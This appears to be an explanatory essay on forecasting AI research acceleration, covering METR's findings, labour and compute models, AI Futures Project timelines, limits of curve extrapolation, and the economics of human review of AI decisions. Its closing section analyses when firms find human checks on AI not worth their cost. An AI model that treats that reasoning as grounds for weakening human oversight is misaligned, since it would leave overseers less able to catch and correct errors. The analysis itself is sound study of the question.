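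However, these comparisons rely mostly on released models, while companies do their research with unreleased ones. The same limitation affects a simpler explanation, that capabilities jumped once when Claude Mythos Preview arrived, with no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit this explanation. But the internal models in METR's graph lie too high for it, and including the recent ones raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

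A jump may still explain part of the gain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data well. That pace is within METR's interval, so the disagreement over the size of the lasting change is fairly small. The internal models are weaker evidence against nostalgebraist's explanation, which also predicts a lasting change of pace and differs only on the cause.

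### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI did cause the doubling, it must be making researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, derives a rough estimate of the speedup.

Cotra starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so the exponential growth rates of the two add. Suppose each normally supplies 50 points of growth out of 100. To reach 200 points while training compute still supplies 50, algorithms have to supply 150, three times as much as before. More generally, if algorithms supply a share s of normal growth, they have to improve 1 + 1/s times as fast to double the total. A share of two-thirds gives 2.5. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

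The next step goes from algorithms to the people who improve them. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so extra labour alone has diminishing returns. Cotra uses a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs, and assumes that the inputs matter about equally:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ (labour)^0.5 × (experiment compute)^0.5

If experiment compute follows its earlier trend, doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. This gives the range of 4 to 9.

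The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute made up for the rising difficulty, and progress stayed steady. At twice the pace, researchers also use up the easy ideas faster, but the company still hires at roughly the old rate. AI's contribution therefore has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months AI would have to speed up labour by a factor of perhaps 10, but stresses that the figure could be substantially more or less.

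| Step | Result | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| From overall progress to algorithms | 2 to 3 times | AI caused most of the doubling; training compute kept growing at its old rate; algorithms supply roughly half to two-thirds of normal progress |
| From algorithms to labour | 4 to 9 times | labour and experiment compute matter equally; experiment compute stayed on trend |
| From the start of the speed-up to now | about 10 times | faster progress uses up easy ideas faster; hiring did not speed up to compensate |

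The result is sensitive to the exponents. With a labour exponent of 0.55, the middle range becomes 3.5 to 7.4, and with 0.3, which makes compute a much tighter bottleneck, it becomes 10 to 39.

Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to a bubble in which every researcher experiences ten days for each day that passes outside. This is a greater speed-up than having ten times as many researchers would give. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines the same quantity, serial labour acceleration, so that at a factor of four a company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having no AI but a staff who could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking.

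Cotra finds support in Anthropic's informal polls, in which staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times in October 2026. The staff answered by choosing emoji on Slack, and METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

Tadepalli first accepted this kind of calculation but changed his mind after working out what it implies. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. A sevenfold acceleration of labour multiplies algorithmic progress by 7^0.55, or about 2.9. This implies that a company would have to lose 91% of its experiment compute to cancel the gain, and that it would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. Tadepalli doubts that researchers at Anthropic would agree with either statement.

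OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median answer was to give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a labour acceleration of about 1.3, enough to speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12%. The 1.3 figure leaves out part of AI's contribution because GPT-5.2 was already useful, and Tadepalli also expects the true value to be higher. Still, the gap between 1.3 and 12 is so wide that at least one of the surveys must be a poor guide to Anthropic's situation.

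### How much compute for experiments could explain

METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but not in the compute researchers use for experiments. Cotra's second step assumes that experiment compute stayed on trend. If it were twice the expected amount, the necessary speed-up of labour under her formula would halve, from 4–9 times to 2–4.5 times.

Tadepalli thinks such an increase is extremely likely. When researchers can test more ideas, each extra unit of compute becomes more valuable to them, so a company that gets real help from AI should give them more compute. In Greenblatt's model, experiment compute growing at twice its trend rate would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI gave no extra help. In a later post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) calculates that if compute is scaled up in proportion to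 AI's help, AI accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration.

This argument relies on what Anthropic had reason to do, without data on what it did. METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the work midway. METR still guessed 80% after seeing internal compute figures that outsiders cannot see.

If Tadepalli is right, AI may still have started the speed-up, because its help made the extra compute worth buying. But the feedback loop would then partly require more chips and data centres, which a company cannot copy as it copies software, and future gains would depend on how fast the company could get them.

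### Which links the new evidence strengthens

Davidson's biggest change of view is about how much research labour better AI supplies. Labour at Anthropic seems to have increased a great deal, and by much more than he had expected from the rise in index scores, which was about two years' worth of normal progress.

Davidson changes his mind less about whether extra labour can raise total research effort without extra compute. Progress roughly doubled while growth in training compute did not speed up, which counts against the most extreme view, that more labour hardly helps unless compute accelerates. This evidence doesn't test the more moderate view, which he finds more plausible, that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers could not discover their benefits without larger training runs. METR foresaw no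 significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

The link from research effort to better AI also looks a little stronger. METR thinks progress sped up in late 2025 partly for reasons unrelated to AI. If so, each unit of research effort may have produced more progress than before.

These revisions depend on one another. Someone who doubts that AI supplied much extra labour still has to explain the faster progress, and Davidson argues that they should raise their estimate of what a given amount of effort achieves. He allows one exception, a large increase in hiring or experiment compute, which is the explanation Tadepalli proposes.

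Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but "it could still go either way". The evidence mostly suggests that AI speeds up research by more than people had thought. There is less evidence on how quickly the remaining work gets harder. Even if the feedback loop is too weak to keep progress accelerating, Davidson expects automating AI research to make progress much faster than it is now.

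### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's findings to forecast dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. METR's figures give roughly the same result, since 80% of a 0.9-fold gain is a gain of about 0.7. By this estimate, AI's effect is five months ahead of the group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*.

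The number surprised them. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance even in the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, their most bullish member. Other specialists had also expected less. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

The forecast concerns two milestones. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the first:

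| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which experiments to run, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of their own speed-up exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed from each index point | July or December 2027 |
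| Davidson's toy model of a software-only feedback loop | some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The full model simulates many possible futures, each with different assumptions about quantities such as the value of extra compute. The forecasters discard every run that does not match the estimated speed-up, which leaves only the assumptions that could have produced it. If they also require a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the forecast date moves later, because this implies that AI's help has been growing more slowly than in most of the remaining runs.

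Filtering a model this way works best when the model is sound and only its settings were uncertain. An outcome that the model gave less than a 4% chance could also mean that the model itself is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for why it had failed but could not reach strong conclusions.

The agreement among the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use METR's estimate or Anthropic's data about itself. An error in either would move several dates together.

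The forecast doesn't depend entirely on an accelerating loop, because the straight-line extension of research taste assumes no further acceleration and still reaches SAR in 2027. So a single lasting change of pace, such as the one nostalgebraist proposes, wouldn't be enough to refute that date. But the calculation takes its plausible settings partly from the filtered model. If AI contributed much less than 1.7, today's AI is probably further from SAR than the calculation assumes.

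All the forecasters now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65% chance of TED-AI arriving before 2028. Before METR's report, Kokotajlo gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The new forecast holds only if nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development. Lifland and colleagues are calling for such a slowdown, preferably an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a SAR.

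Mowshowitz also expects rapid progress but puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Without any slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028.

The 35 to 65% chance of TED-AI also assumes that automated researchers can reach it by doing more AI research, as they do in the AI Futures Project's model. Tadepalli replies that people who expect slower progress usually dispute this step. AI systems may need data from fields outside AI research, and automating AI research might not make those data much easier to collect. For example, it would not shorten a medical trial that has to follow patients for three years. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks at a company that builds AI, so its findings give people who already expected a barrier between SAR and TED-AI no reason to change their minds.

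## Why projecting the curve can fail

Each of these forecasts extrapolates a trend, whether in a time horizon, an index or the help AI gives researchers. A sceptic can accept all the measurements and still reject the forecasts, because past growth is a poor guide to how long growth will last.

### Early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Three quantities can all start at 1 and at first double, or very nearly double, every period, even though one grows exponentially without limit and the other two follow logistic curves with different ceilings.

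| Periods | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling of 100,000 | Logistic, ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32.0 | 31.0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,014 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | about 24,700 | 970 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 91,300 | 999 |

One of the two logistic curves has a ceiling a hundred times higher than the other's. They differ by only 3% after five periods, but 25-fold after fifteen.

When a logistic curve has reached 10% of its ceiling, it is about 10% below the matching exponential, and the two percentages stay about equal as the curve rises. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, which would easily hide a 10% shortfall. A measurement that can be wrong by a factor of two can't by itself reveal a slowdown until the quantity is halfway to its ceiling, when only one doubling is left. More measurements help, but companies release only a few record-setting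 models a year.

The problem also arises with METR's actual data. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to the data, including one that levels off, and all four match the past about equally well. With steady exponential growth, the 50% time horizon reaches one month in September 2028. Two steepening curves reach one month in November 2027 and January 2028, and the curve that levels off almost never does. The analysis also tries a hyperbolic curve, but the data contain almost no information about when it would reach infinity. A commenter from METR objected that results going back to 2019 would favour exponential or slightly faster growth. When the analyst added the older results, the four curves still fitted about equally well.

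Estimating the ceiling is risky too. In February 2026, Ge and colleagues published a logistic curve fitted to METR's data. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025. A logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling, and METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, so the fit implies a ceiling of less than five hours. METR's later revision of its tasks would raise that to about seven hours. But METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in the month the paper was published, and two months later Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

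A more durable idea in their paper is to treat a model's ability as the product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning added to it, each with its own logistic curve. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several such curves, spaced out in time, keeps growing until the last one passes its steepest point, then levels off. On this view, METR's trend depends on new breakthroughs. Their fit put the steepest point of the reasoning curve in June 2026. Models have kept setting records since then, but another technology may have taken over, so the records don't refute the idea. It is hard to test because continued growth can always be attributed to a new technology.

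In the Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually flattens into an S-shape, or sigmoid, but disputes that this helps anyone forecast AI. The ceiling could be far above human ability, and we can't infer its height from the shape of the curve. The sigmoid argument is a good reason for wide uncertainty, but a sceptic who expects a slowdown soon needs to say what will cause it.

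### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. They calculated that the human population would approach infinity on that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population's growth, which leads to a logistic curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger population may protect itself better against hunger, disease and other dangers, and so grow faster. They therefore let the growth rate per person rise with the population N, in proportion to N^(1/k). This gives

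N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where t is the year and t₀ is the year when N becomes infinite. They fitted the formula to 24 population estimates, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

This is a hyperbolic curve. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, and each doubling takes about half the remaining time. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, but under the formula it would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

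The formula matched the historical estimates with a typical error of about 7%. Von Foerster and his colleagues also calculated how well earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the data of their own times. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. They pointed out that they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond the period their data covered.

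The exact day, November 13, was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that it was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Even that range was too narrow, because it measured only the scatter of the data around one chosen curve. *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a curve with an exponent of 1.17, which becomes infinite around 2100, also fits population data reasonably well.

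The forecast did well for three decades. It was fairly accurate through the 1980s and began to fail around 1993, according to the historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed. But the population growth rate had already peaked in 1968, at about 2.1% a year. The formula gave only 1.7% for that year, so the population had got ahead of the curve and took many years to fall behind it. Stuart Umpleby's *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* appeared in *Science* in 1987, 19 years after the peak.

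Population growth had to reach 2.9% a year by 1993 to stay on the curve. It is now about 0.8%. The formula gives about 205 billion people for the start of 2026, but the real figure is a little over 8 billion.

The hidden assumption was that people who live longer and more safely will keep having as many children as before. This was roughly true for most of the period the data covered, but as Cohen told Gibbs, von Foerster left out the possibility that people might choose to have fewer. The curve would also have hit a biological limit, since a population can't double in six months when a pregnancy takes nine. Scott Alexander's essay on the forecast, reposted as Slate Star Codex Abridged's *1960*, points out that even with unlimited resources a population can only grow so much in each generation.

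Von Foerster didn't believe in the date himself. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with him and describes it as a tongue-in-cheek warning about extrapolating from a system that can regulate itself. Von Foerster's paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a way of holding births to a little over two per family, which meant roughly halving the birth rate. Shendruk reports that the global birth rate is now about half its 1960 level.

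The feedback loop in AI research has a similar structure to the one in von Foerster's population model. The population loop broke when greater prosperity stopped leading to more births, and fitting a curve to the earlier data could not have predicted that change.

### Moore's law outlasted its obituaries

Computer chips are the usual counterexample. Moore's law, as *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* describes it, is a pattern in which chips come to hold twice as many transistors roughly every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion, spread over two joined pieces of silicon. That is 26 doublings in 53 years, or one every two years.

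Gordon Moore, the engineer who noticed the pattern in 1965, projected it only ten years ahead. Engineers and journalists have since predicted many times that it would soon end, usually for sensible reasons. Chip features became smaller than the wavelength of the light used to print them, transistors leaked current, and factories became very expensive. Manufacturers kept finding ways around these obstacles, much as Ge and colleagues imagine one technology taking over from another.

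Chip makers tried to keep Moore's law going. They planned products around it and could spend more whenever progress got harder. Families had no comparable reason to keep the world's population on von Foerster's curve. AI resembles chips in this respect, since several of the world's richest companies are working to extend the trend.

A trend can continue even when something people care about more stops improving. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors also ran faster. Then chips became too hot, and clock speeds almost stopped rising. Someone who had projected clock speeds from the 1990s trend would have been badly wrong by 2010, even though transistor counts were still following their trend. The same could happen with an AI benchmark if its scores become a poorer measure of the work they are meant to represent.

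### Thorstad's argument from diminishing returns

Moore's law also became harder to sustain. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling chip density in 2014 took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work. Even chips, one of the great successes of modern technology, needed exponentially growing research effort to keep transistor counts doubling at a steady pace. An intelligence explosion would require progress to keep accelerating for a long time while the problems got harder. Thorstad adds that progress can stall at whichever part of the process improves most slowly, and that any physical system eventually runs into limits on energy and materials. He concludes that people who expect an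 explosion need much stronger evidence than they have offered.

The best reply accepts that ideas get harder to find but points out that better AI also supplies more research effort. A standard equation from the economics of growth, which Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply to AI, includes both effects:

rate of improvement ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

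Here A is the quality of the algorithms and E is the effort to improve them. A larger β means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster, and a larger λ means extra effort helps more. Suppose AI does the research, so that E grows in proportion to A. The rate of improvement is then proportional to A^(1+λ−β), which is Ord's growth rule with r equal to 1 + λ − β. If λ is greater than β, r is greater than 1 and growth is hyperbolic, even though each idea is harder to find than the last. If λ is less than β, percentage growth slows.

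Thorstad needs to show that difficulty rises faster than AI can add useful effort, and the chip figures don't show this. An 18-fold increase in research effort over about 21 doublings means that each doubling took only about 14% more effort than the one before. If every doubling had also made chip researchers more than 14% more productive, Moore's law would have accelerated.

The reply shows that an explosion is possible, but not that it is likely. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same. His essay appeared in September, before METR reported on Anthropic, but METR's findings reveal little about β. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, doubts that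 the dispute matters much in practice, because he expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" with or without an explosion.

### What the trend runs on

Forecasters can also look past the curve to the computing power, money, electricity and researchers behind it.

Genewein and colleagues attribute a 2.5-fold yearly gain in effective compute to investment. A company that spends $10 billion on computing this year and increases its spending 2.5-fold every year will be spending nearly $1 trillion a year in five years and $95 trillion in ten, which is most of what the world economy now produces. Growth in investment therefore has to slow at some point in the next decade, unless AI makes the economy grow far faster.

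Physical limits could come at about the same time. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training runs could probably keep growing at their usual pace until 2030, with electricity the tightest constraint and chip production next. OpenAI's spending projections, which Whitfill and colleagues use, imply that its compute will grow at close to the historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expect growth in both training compute and human research staff to slow, which in their model delays the period from full coding automation to superintelligence by roughly a year.

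Whitfill and colleagues calculate how slower growth in compute would affect METR's time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. Because the horizon and OpenAI's compute each grew at a steady exponential rate from 2018 or 2019 to 2025, the horizon's growth rate in the model is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute's growth rate halves, the horizon takes twice as long to double.

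Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute, so comparing them separates the effect of compute from that of better methods. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line, and the slope was similar in both families. The line flattened a little at the top, and they don't consider the test decisive.

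With OpenAI's projected compute, AI completes month-long tasks with 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins.

The horizon has since grown faster than in their 2029 baseline. If it doubles every 129 days, it will reach a working year in autumn 2028, about when OpenAI expects its compute growth to slow, so a slowdown would come too late to delay that milestone much. If it doubles every seven months, it will reach a working year in spring 2030, and halving compute growth from the start of 2028 would delay that to about 2032.

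The link with compute may also be less strict. The time horizon began growing faster around 2024, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's later speed-up. Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed in February 2026 that no company had yet done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier, though they were extremely uncertain about this. Whitfill and colleagues also count compute used for experiments, so a large rise in that could reconcile their model with the recent data. They acknowledge that their model rules out a software feedback loop by assuming that extra research labour, human or AI, cannot speed up algorithmic progress. If AI researchers can partly replace experiments, the delay should be shorter.

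### The forecasting record

Forecasts of AI progress have been wrong in both directions, sometimes when the same people made them.

The AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, included numerical predictions that its authors later graded. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the measured quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of predicted progress took about 18 months. With more data, they raised the figure to about 75% in July. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70 to 90%.

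The average hides large differences. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. For the 80% time horizon, the result depends on which forecast is used. Progress was 66% as fast as on the group's published graph, which contained an error, but 104% as fast as in a typical run of the model behind the graph.

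A separate survey of forecasters for 2025 shows a similar mix. Respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

*AI 2027* had AI take over coding around the start of 2027. By the end of 2025 the forecast had moved several years later, and in 2026 it moved earlier. The table gives the median forecast dates for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

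| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| Early 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Both forecasters brought the date forward by about two years in less than nine months. Some of that came from new measurements, which led them to shorten their estimates of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months in one case and 4.5 in the other, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). But Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That judgement about the target removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. Two people with the same curve can therefore disagree by years. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive before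 June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours was too low, even though she had set it above the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, she explains why the result for Claude Opus 4.6 changed her mind within weeks. The estimate for that model was imprecise, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. But the model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and ten months of progress were still to come. Her new guess was more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

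That may turn out to be too high, since the work-week horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra only matches the upper end of Cotra's January range. She said the horizon might shoot up because most large projects consist of many shorter tasks, so an agent that reliably handles two-week tasks might be able to manage much larger projects by dividing them up. She expected this to work for some software projects but not all, because somebody still has to understand how the parts fit together.

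### When a trend deserves trust

Trends are easier to trust when someone knows what drives them. Chip makers could say which improvement in manufacturing would produce the next doubling. Von Foerster had a theory too, but he tested only whether the population had followed the curve, not whether prosperity still led to more births. AI falls between the two. More compute and more reinforcement learning plainly help, but no accepted theory explains why they should make the time horizon grow exponentially. Fithian points out that METR doesn't use release dates to estimate a horizon, so the exponential is purely an observed pattern. Epoch AI compared curves and found an acceleration but couldn't determine its shape.

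The trend can also continue only if its inputs can keep growing. For AI, they probably can until about 2028, but the case for continued growth is weaker after 2030 unless AI itself supplies much of the research. People can also decide to stop supplying the inputs. The August forecasts by Lifland and colleagues assume that companies go as fast as they technically can. A deliberate slowdown would break the trend, much as smaller families broke von Foerster's population trend.

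Finally, a projection should be short compared with the data behind it, but years are a misleading measure of length. Von Foerster and his colleagues went only 4% beyond their data in years, but their forecast was longer than their data when measured in doublings. On their curve, the population had doubled fewer than five times between the time of Christ and 1958, and it had to double six more times by the start of 2026.

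The AI projections do better by this standard. The time horizon doubled about nine times between GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and the work week reported for GPT-6 Astra. A working month is only two doublings further, and compute should still be growing quickly when those are due. A working year is between five and six doublings away, more than half the number recorded since GPT-4, so that projection deserves less confidence, and human-level AI does not correspond to any point on METR's scale.

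A new record is weak evidence that a trend is intact. The world's population was still ahead of von Foerster's curve almost two decades after the population growth rate had peaked. A longer doubling time or slower growth in compute would give an earlier warning of a slowdown.

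## Why efficiency favours handing decisions to AI

Firms would have reasons to give AI more decisions even if it stopped improving. To decide whether staff should keep checking a program's work, a manager needs to know how often the program is wrong, what its mistakes cost and what the checking costs. She can find this in last month's figures, without a forecast of AI capabilities. People who think the pressure to delegate matters more than the capability trend start from this calculation.

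### When a human check pays for itself

Suppose software makes a decision and a person can review it before it takes effect. The review pays for itself only if

c × p × L > R

where p is the software's error rate, L is the loss from each error, c is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and R is the cost of the review, including any delay.

Say an insurer uses software to settle small claims. The software gets 2% of them wrong, each error costs $500, and a reviewer catches half the errors. Reviewing a claim then prevents $5 in losses on average. If the review costs $8, the insurer does better without it. If each error costs $100,000, the same review prevents $1,000 in losses on average, so the insurer keeps it.

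The break-even point is a loss of R / (c × p), or $800 in this example. It rises as the software improves:

| Error rate | Share of errors caught | Smallest loss per error that justifies an $8 review |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | $800 |
| 0.2% | 50% | $8,000 |
| 0.2% | 10% | $40,000 |
| 0.02% | 10% | $400,000 |

As software's error rate falls, human reviewers probably catch a smaller share of its errors. Better software stops making obvious mistakes, and the remaining ones are harder to spot. Staying alert also gets harder when errors are rare. At an error rate of 0.02%, someone who reviews 50 decisions a day will come across an average of one error every 100 working days.

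Reviewers can also do harm by overruling correct decisions, so high stakes justify keeping a human only if the reviewer prevents more harm than they cause. Suppose a reviewer wrongly overrules 1% of correct decisions, and each of these mistakes costs as much as a software error. If the software's error rate is 2%, the reviewer corrects 100 errors in every 10,000 decisions and introduces 98. At $100,000 per error, the review is worth $20 per decision, compared with $1,000 if the reviewer introduced no errors. If the software's error rate falls to 0.2%, the reviewer corrects 10 errors and introduces about 100, so the review loses about $900 per decision, not counting the reviewer's pay.

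A firm can also have people review only some decisions. Suppose the software flags the 10% of small claims with its lowest confidence scores, and these contain 80% of its errors. The error rate among flagged claims is 16%, so reviewing one saves $40 on average, while reviewing any other claim saves about $1. The insurer keeps its reviewers for the flagged claims only. But because the software selects those claims, the reviewers never see the errors it makes with high confidence.

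The firm counts only the losses it bears itself. If a wrong decision costs the insurer $500 and the customer another $9,500, an $8 review that prevents $100 of harm on average saves the insurer only $5, so the insurer drops the review. Courts and regulators can make the firm pay for more of the harm, which raises L. Even then, a firm can't lose more than it owns. Suppose each decision has a one in ten million chance of causing $10 billion of damage, and a reviewer would catch half of those errors. The review is worth $500 to society, but only $5 to the owners of a firm worth $100 million.

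### How well people and AI work together

The best evidence on whether people improve on an AI's decisions is a preregistered meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It covers experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, 74 qualified, with 106 experiments and 370 separate results.

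The experiments measured performance in different units, so Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. A positive value means the pair did better.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
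| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI helped people, but the average human-AI pair did worse than its better member alone. Pairs did better on creative tasks such as writing and making images, though only 34 results came from such tasks and the gain could be zero. They suggest that creative work divides naturally, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person picked the final answer.

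In most firms, a person reviews the AI's answer and makes the final decision, as in over 95% of the human–AI systems in the data. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments by Cabrera and others that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, an AI was 73% accurate and people alone were 55% accurate. People who saw the AI's answers reached 69%, so they changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. In classifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. To get from 73% to 90%, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. People who are good at a task seem to be better at judging when to trust the AI.

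If this pattern holds outside the laboratory, each improvement in AI means that human review starts to make results worse on some tasks where it used to help. Explanations and confidence ratings from the AI made no significant difference on average.

Better working conditions might make reviewers more useful. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same 74 studies and found that only 10 told participants whether their answers were right. The typical participant had one session of about 30 cases and no practice. Human–AI pairs scored 0.12 relative to their better member when people got feedback and −0.17 when they didn't. They scored 0.30 with both feedback and explanations from the AI, and −0.31 with explanations alone. The estimates with feedback are imprecise, and no study deliberately varied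 feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

Feedback is also hard to get in many jobs. A lender may wait years to learn that a loan was bad and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

Another option is to collect the judgements separately and combine them by a fixed rule. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for about 2,100 realistic written cases. Mixed groups of doctors and AI models were more accurate than either doctors or AI alone, because the two made different kinds of error that partly cancelled out. This is a good reason to keep people involved even where AI is more accurate on average. But several doctors per case cost far more than one reviewer, so under the review-cost model, using them is justified mainly where errors cause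 large losses.

### How a good AI changes the person beside it

The share of errors a reviewer catches also depends on effort. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model of authority to study this. A firm lets either an employee or an AI choose a project. The AI finds the firm's best project with probability E. The employee finds her own favourite with probability e, and raising e takes effort. Her favourite gives the firm a share α of the benefit it would get from its best project, and the firm's best project gives her a share β of the benefit she would get from her favourite. As in the original model, whoever is in charge accepts the other's suggestion only if they have found nothing themselves.

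The firm's average payoff, as a share of the full benefit, is eα + (1 − e)E if the employee is in charge and E + (1 − E)eα if the AI is.

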